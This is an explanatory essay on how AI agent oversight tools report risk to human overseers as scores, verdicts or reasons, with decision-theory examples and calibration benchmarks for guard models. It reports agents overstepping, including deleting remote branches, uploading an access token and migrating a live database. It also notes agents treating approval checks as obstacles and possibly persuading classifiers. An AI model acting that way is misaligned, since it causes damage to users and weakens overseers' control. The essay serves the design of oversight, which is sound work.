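# How AI oversight tools report risk to people: probabilities, verdicts or reasons

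## What an oversight tool can report to a person

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run commands, send requests over a network and operate other programs. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, but the exceptions can be damaging, even when the agent isn't malicious and no attacker is involved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, went further than the user wanted, and the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a database in live use.

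Developers contain this kind of damage with a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can technically reach, and approval prompts, which require a person's agreement before the agent can act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for the coding agent Codex, describes how the two work together. In the usual setting, Codex can edit files and run commands in its working folder, without network access. It has to ask for approval before editing a file elsewhere or running a command that needs the network.

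Reviewing an agent's commands takes a lot of effort. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how users at OpenAI and elsewhere respond. Some turn the sandbox off. Some write standing permissions that are far too broad, such as one for every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer could want to run. Others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reading.

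An oversight tool is software that examines an agent's proposed or completed action and reports on its risk. Most current ones are themselves language models. Some tools block the action themselves, while others pass their findings to an overseer, the person who reads the report and decides whether the action goes ahead. When a tool reports to a person, someone has to choose what form the report takes.

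### Score, verdict and reason

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to tidy its shared drive. The agent proposes to delete a folder of old drafts that lies outside the project folder. An oversight tool examines the deletion before it runs, and the overseer sees one of three lines:

- "7% chance of destroying wanted files"
- "allow"
- "breaks rule 4: no deletion outside the project folder"

The first line is a score, a number that the tool reports for an action, ideally the probability that the action is harmful. The second is a verdict, a category such as allow or block, or low, medium or high risk. The third is a reason, the tool's stated basis for its report. A reason can be either a cited rule, which names the specific clause of a written policy that the action breaks, as here, or a free-text rationale, which is an explanation in the tool's own words, such as that a colleague opened the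 folder yesterday.

All three lines can be true of the same deletion. If the firm has set a threshold of 10%, so that the tool blocks only actions that score above it, the tool reports a score of 7% as "allow". The overseer can't work out the score from that verdict, because "allow" could also stand for 0.01%. The verdict also doesn't show the threshold, which reflects an earlier judgement about how bad losing a folder is compared with interrupting someone's afternoon, made by someone who may never have seen this drive.

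The cited rule is easy to check, since anyone can see from the folder's path whether it lies outside the project. Its weakness is that breaking a rule isn't the same as causing harm. The old drafts may be files nobody wants, and the agent could delete the firm's only copy of a contract from inside the project folder without breaking rule 4. A score of 7% estimates the probability of harm directly, but a single deletion can't show whether the score was right, because 7% is compatible with the files being wanted or unwanted. Checking it takes many actions and a test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about seven in a hundred of the actions scored 7% should prove harmful.

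### Four meanings of a risk number

The score in the example is labeled "chance of destroying wanted files". If the tool reported only "risk: 7", the overseer would have to guess what the 7 measures, because "risk" can mean at least four different quantities.

The probability of harm is how likely the bad outcome is, and severity is how bad it would be. Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the severity. If replacing the old drafts would take 40 hours, and there is a 7% chance that somebody wants them, the expected loss is 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 hours. Ranking the same actions by each of these three quantities can give three different orders, as a made-up example of an afternoon's work on the shared drive shows.

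| Proposed action | Probability of harm | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder of old drafts | 7% | 40 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Delete a report that software can regenerate | 50% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reorganise the customer database | 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |

The regenerable report has the highest probability of harm, the database has the highest severity, and the old drafts have the highest expected loss. A tool could reasonably label any of the three "high risk".

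The fourth quantity is the tool's confidence in its own label. If a classifier labels the deletion "safe" with 93% confidence, that implies a 7% chance of harm only if "safe" means that the deletion will do no harm. If the label means "matches no rule on the list", then 93% is the chance that the tool has matched the rules correctly, and the old drafts could still be precious. What a confidence level implies about risk also depends on which label it is attached to. The implied chance that the action is unsafe is 40% for "safe, 60%" and 60% for "unsafe, 60%". A tool can also be 95% confident that an outcome would be of medium severity without estimating how likely that outcome is.

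*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of a severity score. To study flagged sessions, Anthropic had a model grade each one from 0 to 10. A 0 meant a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. The scale did not measure likelihood, so a 7 does not mean a 70% or 7% chance of harm. A second scale, also from 0 to 10, graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

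Other scales are harder to interpret. Snyk, a security company, scans "skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Snyk's *codex-review* (2026) rates one skill MEDIUM, with the words "high risk: 0.90", because the skill reads code from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions. Snyk's *codex-reference* (2026) rates another skill MEDIUM, but with the words "low risk: 0.35", because its instructions might let an agent modify system services. Perhaps MEDIUM grades the severity of the problem and the decimal is the scanner's confidence that the problem is there. If so, "high risk" is the wrong name for the number. These scans rate skills rather than actions, but an overseer who saw such a line in an approval prompt would have the same trouble interpreting it.

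Verbal categories usually combine likelihood and severity. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists "destructive actions with significant risk of irreversible damage" among the things OpenAI wants its reviewer to block. "Significant risk" is about likelihood and "irreversible damage" is about severity, but the phrase gives no rule for weighing one against the other. That may be a good instruction for a reviewer, but it means an overseer who reads "high risk" can't tell whether the tool has found a likely nuisance or an unlikely catastrophe. These call for different responses. For the nuisance, it may be enough to make a backup and go ahead.

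### What current products return, and to whom

Auto-review is OpenAI's substitute for the human approver in Codex. When a user switches it on, a request that would have stopped the agent goes to a second agent instead. The reviewer is separate because, as Trębacz and colleagues explain, training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, so it tends to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to assess the boundary. It receives a shortened transcript and the exact action, and returns a decision with a rationale, which is a verdict plus a free-text reason in the terms used above.

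Both go first to the main agent. After a denial, OpenAI's Codex passes the rationale back with an instruction to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. The user can open a list of recent denials and approve one for a single retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

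The Codex app shows a status for each review, such as Approved or Denied. According to OpenAI, the entry can also include a risk level and an assessment of user authorisation, meaning how far the user has permitted the action. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions can proceed only if they are sufficiently authorised and no rule forbids them, and critical-risk actions can't proceed. OpenAI (2026) describes its internal use of Codex in the same way. An action can therefore be rated high risk and still be approved. For the shared drive, this would mean that the deletion is dangerous and that the user asked for exactly this deletion.

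Codex's reviewer used to produce a number as well. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced it in March 2026, had the reviewer automatically approve an action only if the risk score was below 80. Later that month, charley-oai (2026), in *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*, specified that the reviewer would send the user interface a status and, optionally, a risk score, a risk level and a rationale. The current manual mentions the risk level but not the score. The old score makes more sense as a grade on the designers' own scale than as a probability. If 80 had meant an 80% chance of harm, the rule would have automatically approved a deletion with a 79% chance of destroying somebody's work.

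An experimental Codex feature from October 2025 added a model-written risk assessment and summary to the prompt that asks the user for approval (*codex-app-server*, 2025). If the model took longer than five seconds, the user got the ordinary prompt.

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has experimented with the same idea. In its notes on the releases of May and early June 2026, GitHub (2026) lists an experimental feature that adds AI-generated risk levels and short safety explanations to the prompts for terminal commands. The user therefore sees a verdict and a reason when deciding whether to approve a command. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes a setting, Assisted permissions, in which a language model assesses each of the agent's actions and the user has to confirm only those that the model does not approve. With this setting, the prompt is itself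 a verdict, because it appears only when the model has not approved the action.

Claude Code's auto mode is closest to Auto-review. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic, routine steps such as reading files skip the check, and a classifier handles the rest in two stages. The first stage is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers with one word, yes to block or no to allow. Only a yes triggers the second stage, which reasons step by step about the same material. The software gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action.

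One case from Anthropic's log closely resembles the shared drive case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. This is a good reason, specific and easy to check, and it contains no probability. But the block and its reason go back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. The software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

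In both Codex and Claude Code, when the oversight tool blocks an agent's action and the agent asks its user for permission, the explanation of the danger can come from the agent itself. Even an excellent reason from the tool may then reach the user only in the agent's paraphrase.

Guard models, a more general type of oversight tool, are language models that developers have trained or prompted to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard popularized the format of answering "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the code of a hazard category. The category gives more information than a verdict but less than a full reason. In the case of the old drafts, the overseer would learn from "unsafe: data loss" what kind of harm to look for, but not which files or which rule were involved.

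None of these products, as their makers describe them, gives the overseer a probability of harm. The 7% in the running example is hypothetical, and most evidence on how people would use such a number has to come from other sources.

### What counts as a better decision

Two rates measure how often overseers make mistakes. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions they approve, and the other is the share of harmless actions they refuse. Neither is very useful alone, because an overseer could reduce the first to zero by refusing everything, or the second by approving everything.

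Overall accuracy doesn't solve this, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 50 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is then 0.5%. An overseer who approves all 10,000 without reading them is right 99.5% of the time but lets through all 50 harmful actions.

Anthropic published both error rates for its classifier, and they show that reducing one can increase the other. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they rest on only 52 real cases. Applied to the 10,000 actions above, the first stage would stop about 846 harmless actions and let about 3 harmful ones through. The full system would stop about 40 harmless actions and let 8 or 9 harmful ones through.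 It would therefore avoid roughly 155 needless refusals for each additional harmful action it allowed, which is a good tradeoff if the harm is a lost scratch file and a terrible one if it is a lost customer database.

Either rate is only as good as somebody's judgement of which actions were harmful. Trębacz and colleagues test safety on constructed dangerous cases, so they know the right answer in advance. For usability, they take requests that users had approved and count how many the reviewer also approves. That is a reasonable measure of friction, but it treats the users' approvals as correct, and the same paper says that users approve commands they don't understand. Whether deleting the old drafts counts as harm also depends on what the firm asked for, as well as on what is in the folder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong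 about whether the user had consented to it.

The third measure is time, which covers the seconds an overseer spends on each decision and the number of times the agent has to stop and wait. A report that takes a minute to read may improve a single decision but fail over a working day because people stop reading it.

A fair comparison of scores, verdicts and reasons would give overseers the same actions to review and the same findings, and vary only the form of the report. It would include cases where the tool is wrong, because only those can reveal overreliance (following a mistaken report). It would also record how often overseers approve harmful actions and how often they refuse harmless ones. If people who read "high risk" refuse more harmful deletions and more harmless ones in equal measure, the label has made them more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

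## Decision theory: what a score, a verdict or a reason is worth to the person deciding

### The approval rule

The overseer of the shared drive can make two mistakes. Approving a harmful deletion costs H, and refusing a harmless one costs D, while correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of harm is p, approving has an expected cost of pH and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Approving is cheaper when pH < (1 − p)D. Solving for p gives the rule:

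approve if p < D / (D + H)

Suppose colleagues would lose 9 hours waiting, in addition to the 40 hours needed to replace the old drafts, so H = 49. If the overseer refuses a harmless deletion, somebody spends an hour sorting the folder by hand, so D = 1. The threshold is 1/50, or 2%. A score of 7% is well above that, so the overseer should refuse. Approving would lose 0.07 × 49 = 3.43 hours on average, compared with 0.93 × 1 = 0.93 hours for refusing.

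Now suppose the overseer copies the folder to a backup disk first. A mistaken deletion then loses only 4 hours, the time it takes somebody to notice and restore the files. The threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%, so the overseer should now approve at the same score of 7%, with an expected loss of 0.28 hours. Making the copy also takes time, but it saves time on average if it takes less than 39 minutes.

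A tool that blocks only actions scored above 50% reports "allow" in both situations, which is right with the backup and wrong without it. Its verdict depends on how the designer, rather than the person deciding, weighs the two possible mistakes. Rearranging the rule shows that a designer who sets the threshold at t treats a wrong approval as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless refusal. At 50% the two mistakes count equally, and at the firm's own 10% a wrong approval counts nine times as much. In the example the true ratio is 49 before the backup and 4 after it.

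The rule comes from medicine, where a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) say to treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Refusing an action corresponds to treating, so their B is the harm from a wrong approval, their H is the harm from a needless refusal, and the two formulas are the same. They also warn that the formula breaks down when doctors define the disease by the outcome they want to prevent, because that outcome then affects both the probability and the values of B and H. Overseers can make the same mistake. If "risk: 7" already combines likelihood with severity, comparing it with a threshold that also depends on severity counts severity twice.

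### Why a verdict can't be worth more than its score

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result about this in the early 1950s. Signal B is a "garbling" of signal A if someone who saw only A could produce B, perhaps by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the world. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem in its modern form: B is a garbling of A exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses, does at least as well with A as with B.

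A verdict computed from a score is a simple garbling of it, because the tool compares the score with a threshold and reports only the result. One direction of the theorem is easy to see in this case. An overseer who has the score can apply the threshold themselves and do whatever they would have done with the verdict, so the score is worth at least as much to them.

How much the overseer loses depends on whether the cutoff suits the hours they would lose to each kind of mistake. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions with calibrated scores, of which 900 score 0.1%, 90 score 7% and 10 score 60%. The table gives the expected hours lost to mistakes for an overseer who makes the best possible use of each kind of report.

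| | Score | Verdict cut at 2% | Verdict cut at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup (H = 49) | 132 | 132 | 357 |
| Backup (H = 4) | 33 | 53 | 33 |

Each cut loses nothing in the situation it fits, but loses 20 or 225 hours in the other, depending on the cut. Only the score is best in both situations. The figure of 53 also assumes that the overseer knows to ignore every "block". An overseer who obeyed them would lose 91 hours.

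Blackwell's ordering is partial, and it doesn't rank reasons against scores. Nobody can work out from "7%" that the folder lies outside the project, or get 7% from "breaks rule 4". An ideal user would want both, but which is worth more depends on the decision and on what the overseer already knows.

### Where real overseers differ from ideal ones

The ideal user knows how a signal relates to harm, updates beliefs correctly, spends no time or effort reading the report, and wants the same things after reading it as before. When one of these assumptions fails, a less detailed report can lead to better decisions.

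*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) compared probabilities with verdicts in a study of 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision on a loan application. Some saw an AI model's risk score as a probability, and others saw only whether it was above a cutoff. Those given a 50% cutoff were 4 percentage points more accurate than those given the probability, and about 7% faster. They also did better than those given a cutoff of 30% or 70%. This is because people misjudge scores near the boundary, and pooling those scores with the clear cases pushes people towards the right answer.

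The experiment's conditions favored verdicts in two ways, though. Both kinds of mistake were equally bad, so 50% was the right threshold for everyone, and the applications held no useful information that the AI lacked. An overseer who has just made a backup that the tool doesn't know about faces different consequences from a mistake and has information the tool lacks.

In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people had something to add to the AI's assessments. When they had to make every decision, showing them the AI's exact probability worked best, but a "stoplight" policy with only three possible signals did about as well. The signals were also probabilities, so this is evidence that rounding a score may do little harm, but it doesn't show that a label such as "high risk" would have worked equally well. Participants also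 gave the AI too little weight when it was confident, mostly because they overrated their own information.

A report can also change what the overseer wants. Someone who expects blame for overruling a "block" verdict has a new reason to follow it that has nothing to do with the files. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyses a model of this kind and finds that withholding predictions close to the decision threshold can improve decisions, even though it gives the overseer less information.

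### Combining a score with what the overseer knows

Overseers often have information that the tool lacks. The correct way to combine it with a score is to convert the score to odds and multiply by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that information if the action is harmful divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is harmless.

A score of 7% equals odds of 7 to 93. Suppose the overseer knows that a colleague opened the folder yesterday, and that this is five times as common for folders somebody wants as for folders nobody wants. The odds become 35 to 93, or a probability of 27%. With the backup in place the threshold is 20%, so this fact changes the decision from approve to refuse.

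That calculation is right only if the tool's estimate didn't already account for the colleague's visit. If the tool used the access log, the 7% already reflects the visit, and multiplying by five counts it twice. The correct probability is then still 7%, and the correct decision is still to approve. The overseer can't tell from the number alone whether the visit was included. A rationale that mentions the visit shows that it was, and this is the main theoretical argument for giving reasons.

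Double counting can also make an overseer too relaxed. Suppose the overseer remembers that somebody archived the drafts last month, which is ten times as common when a deletion is harmless as when it is harmful. The odds fall to 0.7 to 93, or about 0.75%, which is below the 2% threshold, so the overseer approves without making a backup. If the tool's estimate already included the archive, the probability is still 7% and approving loses 3.43 hours on average.

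*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how large the error can be when a person treats overlapping evidence as independent. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If both flags were based entirely on the same spot on the same X-ray, the second would add no information. The probability would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who thought the flags were independent would put it at 83.1%.

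Their general model measures overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who understands how accurate the AI is, but treats its evidence as entirely new, always benefits from the AI if λ is below one half. If λ is above one half, the AI helps that person only when its precision (the inverse of its error variance) is more than 2λ − 1 times the combined precision of the person's prior beliefs and own evidence.

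For example, suppose the prior, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence each have a precision of 1, and the overlap is 80%. Working alone, the person has a mean squared error of 0.50. An ideal user of the AI would reduce it to 0.47, but someone who double counts the overlap ends up at 0.51, worse than without the AI. Blackwell's result fails for this person even though the AI's signal is informative. The exact figures don't carry over to overseers, because the model concerns estimates of a quantity rather than decisions to approve or refuse. Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate what is new to the person from what is redundant, and this remedy probably does carry over. A well-chosen reason can make that separation, unlike a score.

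There is some evidence that experts double count evidence they share with an AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, describe an earlier study of radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. The belief-updating model that best fitted the radiologists' judgements assumed that they ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. In that model, they also gave the AI too little weight, which would offset some of the double counting.

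Verdicts are harder still to combine with private knowledge, because the overseer can't get a likelihood ratio from a verdict without knowing the tool's error rates. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's full classifier blocked 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, so a block multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 207. If one action in 200 is dangerous, a blocked action has about an even chance of being dangerous.

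Kovach and colleagues tested how people respond to bare verdicts. Their 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then told them "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their estimates. People who were already fairly sure hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but changed them a lot when it disagreed. The pattern was the same when participants knew the AI's accuracy. Standard versions of Bayes' rule predict small changes for people who are nearly certain, even when the evidence goes against them. An overseer who behaved like these participants would learn almost nothing from "allow" on a deletion that already looked fine, and might overreact to a mistaken "block".

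### When a calibrated score still doesn't fit the overseer

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated scores, which real tools may not produce, may not be enough for an overseer to make the best decisions. If the overseer uses only the score, the best policy is to compare it with a threshold. But if the overseer also has private knowledge, in some situations no sensible way of using a calibrated score leads to the best decisions. "Sensible" here means that a higher risk score, or greater worry on the overseer's part, never makes the overseer more willing to approve.

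A made-up example shows how this can happen. The overseer has the backup, so the threshold is 20%. They form a first impression of each deletion before seeing the score.

| Score | First impression | Deletions | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Calm | 960 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2% | Worried | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 10% | Calm | 600 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 10% | Worried | 400 | 60 | 15% |

Both scores are calibrated, since 20 of the 1,000 deletions scored 2% are harmful and 100 of the 1,000 scored 10% are. When the score is 2%, the tool has found nothing alarming, so an overseer who is worried anyway usually has information that the tool lacks. When the score is 10%, the worry often comes from the same file dates that raised the score. The best policy is therefore to refuse the 40 deletions that score 2% and worry the overseer, and to approve the 400 that score 10% and worry the overseer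 just as much. Nobody would choose that policy without seeing this table. The best sensible policy is to approve everything, which loses 480 hours instead of 460.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores "human-aligned" if the true probability of harm never falls when the score and the person's own worry both rise. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, a worried overseer would see 30% instead of 2%, and 15% instead of 10%. The tool needs the overseer's level of worry before it can report a score, so the overseer would have to record a first impression of every action.

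One test of the idea used existing data from 471 people on four tasks, such as identifying cities from photographs and detecting sarcasm. AI advice improved people's judgements on all four tasks, but people with advice did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. That fits the theory, though the tasks can differ in many other ways.

Their later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), held the task constant. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated for three groups of about 100 people, but the researchers biased the visible cards so that alignment was worse in one group than in the other two. Among people whose first guess was the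 wrong bet, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the right one.

A fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group's, but the AI's confidence was multicalibrated to correct for it. The correction raised the rate of right final guesses by only about 2 points. This smaller figure matters more for designing oversight tools, because a developer can adjust the scores but can't choose what the overseer has already seen.

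### Reasons that add something new

If overlap is the problem, a good reason should contain information the overseer is missing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a new signal adds to people's actual decisions. It calculates how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with those decisions and the signal than with the decisions alone. The gain is close to zero if people have already used the information in the signal.

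They applied the method to data on spotting deepfakes (faked videos). The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%.

Guo and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. One version of the AI used two house features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. With this AI's prediction alone, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a standard explanation, which listed how much each feature had moved the prediction, made no real difference (5.88 points). When the explanation also highlighted the features that provided new information, the error fell by 6.94 points. Highlighting improved the result by only about one point, in a task designed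 so that the AI had something to add, but this suggests that an explanation's content matters more than whether one is given.

The most useful reason depends on what the reader already knows. In the shared drive example, an overseer who has already looked at the folder's path gains nothing from "breaks rule 4" but may gain a lot from "a colleague opened it yesterday". *ComplLLM* (2026) applies this idea to free text by training language models to explain signals that the decision-maker hasn't yet used.

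### Reasons that make checking cheaper

So far the overseer has had only two options, but a third is to look into the matter before deciding. Suppose that a check takes k hours and always reveals whether the deletion is harmful. The overseer then makes no mistakes and pays only k. Checking is the best option when k is less than both pH and (1 − p)D, the expected costs of approving and refusing without a check. In terms of the score, this means:

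check if k/H < p < 1 − k/D

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, described the same structure for medical tests. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold and treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only between the two.

A reason can help by making the check quicker, which lowers k. If the tool reports only "7%", the overseer might have to open the drafts and ask around, which takes half an hour. If it also reports that a particular colleague opened the folder yesterday, a five-minute call may be enough. Without a backup, the half-hour check is worthwhile for scores between about 1% and 50%, and the five-minute check for scores between about 0.2% and 92%. A score of 7% is within both ranges, so the overseer should check either way, and the reason saves 25 minutes.

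With the backup, the reason changes the decision. Approving without a check loses an average of 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes. A half-hour check would take longer than that, but a five-minute call saves 12 minutes on average. If the score were 0.1%, approving would lose less than half a minute on average, and even the call would waste time. The score therefore helps the overseer decide whether to check and the reason shortens the check, while the verdict "allow" alone does neither.

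Checks are rarely perfect, and a quick one may miss more. Suppose the colleague doesn't always know who needs the drafts, so the call misses a share m of harmful deletions. Without a backup, the expected loss from relying on the call is 0.083 + 0.07 × m × 49 hours. This is less than the 0.93 hours for refusing outright only if m is below about 25%. A reason that sends the overseer to an unreliable source can therefore lead to worse decisions than no reason, especially if it replaces a slower and more thorough search.

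A check with more than two possible results complicates the decision further. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors will test too little if they treat a graded test as simply positive or negative, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The colleague's answer may be graded too. "I might need one of them" is a good reason to refuse if there is no backup, but probably not if there is one.

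Checking a cited rule takes even less effort, but the overseer may learn nothing from it beyond the score. If the tool already used the folder's path to arrive at 7%, the probability that somebody wants the drafts is still 7% after the overseer confirms that the deletion breaks rule 4. The check is worthwhile if the firm forbids all such deletions, because the overseer can then decide from the breach alone, without estimating the harm. If rule 4 is only a warning sign, the overseer still has to find out whether anyone wants the files.

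## Benchmark tests of whether safety scores match the frequency of harm

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a score of 7% means a 7% chance of harm. Researchers can test this by running a tool on examples they already know to be harmful or harmless and comparing its scores with how often the examples are harmful. Nearly all of these tests use chat messages, such as requests for help with a crime, rather than agents' actions.

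### Computed and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" therefore has a logit for both words, although its user normally sees only the winner. To get a probability, researchers ignore all other tokens and normalise these two logits, z:

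P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If the logits are 5 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 7.4), or about 95%. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 3 here.

The other method is to ask the model to write a probability as ordinary text. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. Computing token probabilities also requires access to the logits, but Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that commercial guardrails often return only a decision.

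### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of predictions in a bin, and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a guard labels 100 actions. It gives 80 of the labels with an average confidence of 95%, and 68 of those (85%) are right. It gives the other 20 with an average confidence of 60%, and 13 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points, usually written as 9% or 0.09.

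"Confidence" here usually means confidence in whichever label the guard chose, which can hide the mistakes that matter most to an overseer, harmful actions labelled safe. Suppose a guard labels 50 actions "safe" and 50 "unsafe", all with 90% confidence. If 40 of the "safe" labels and all 50 "unsafe" labels are right, overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero. But 20% of the actions labelled safe are harmful, twice the 10% implied by the guard's confidence.

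### Guard models tested on chat messages

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first broad measurement, covering nine guard models and 12 public datasets of users' prompts and chatbots' responses. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence. The Llama Guard family's errors were mostly misses. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones.

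Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers have disguised to get past safety measures. The guards' ECE on these prompts ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. The 34.9% was WildGuard's, even though it classified the prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags.)

If the ECE of 34.9% and the F1 score of 92.8% describe the same predictions, most of the ECE must come from correct labels with too little confidence. That F1 score means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels. An overseer would have seen only moderate confidence scores for attacks that the guard had correctly detected.

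Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the responses. One guard had an ECE of 3.0% on 62 jailbreak responses from Qwen and 30.1% on 45 from Solar. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that a firm should recheck its oversight tool's scores when it changes the model behind its agent.

Newer guards have done somewhat better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard. Unlike most guards, it hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe, then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two results gives the probability. The table compares LLaDA-Guard with four other guards on seven datasets.

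| Guard | Average ECE | Average log loss | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 | 5% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 20% |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the right answer, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A guard that always gave a probability of 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4's log loss was much higher, although its ECE was unremarkable.

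Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all examples on which each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. Their chart shows a low rate for LLaDA-Guard and a substantially higher one for Qwen3Guard. The strongest conventional guards, including WildGuard, did worse than LLaDA-Guard on this rate, on ECE, or on both.

Another of their experiments shows that a score can reflect something other than the item being rated. They paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's probability that the response was unsafe rose by an average of 39 percentage points, and LLaDA-Guard's by 10. An oversight tool with this weakness might give a harmless deletion a high risk score because of something suspicious earlier in the session.

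Developers can also train a guard to output a probability from the start. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had chatbots begin a response and then complete it in 16 ways. A judge model labelled each completion, and the guard learned to predict the share labelled unsafe. The guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 72% lower than that of the best existing method. But the same judge model supplied the correct answers for the test, so the result shows agreement with that judge rather than with actual harm.

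### Correcting the scores afterwards

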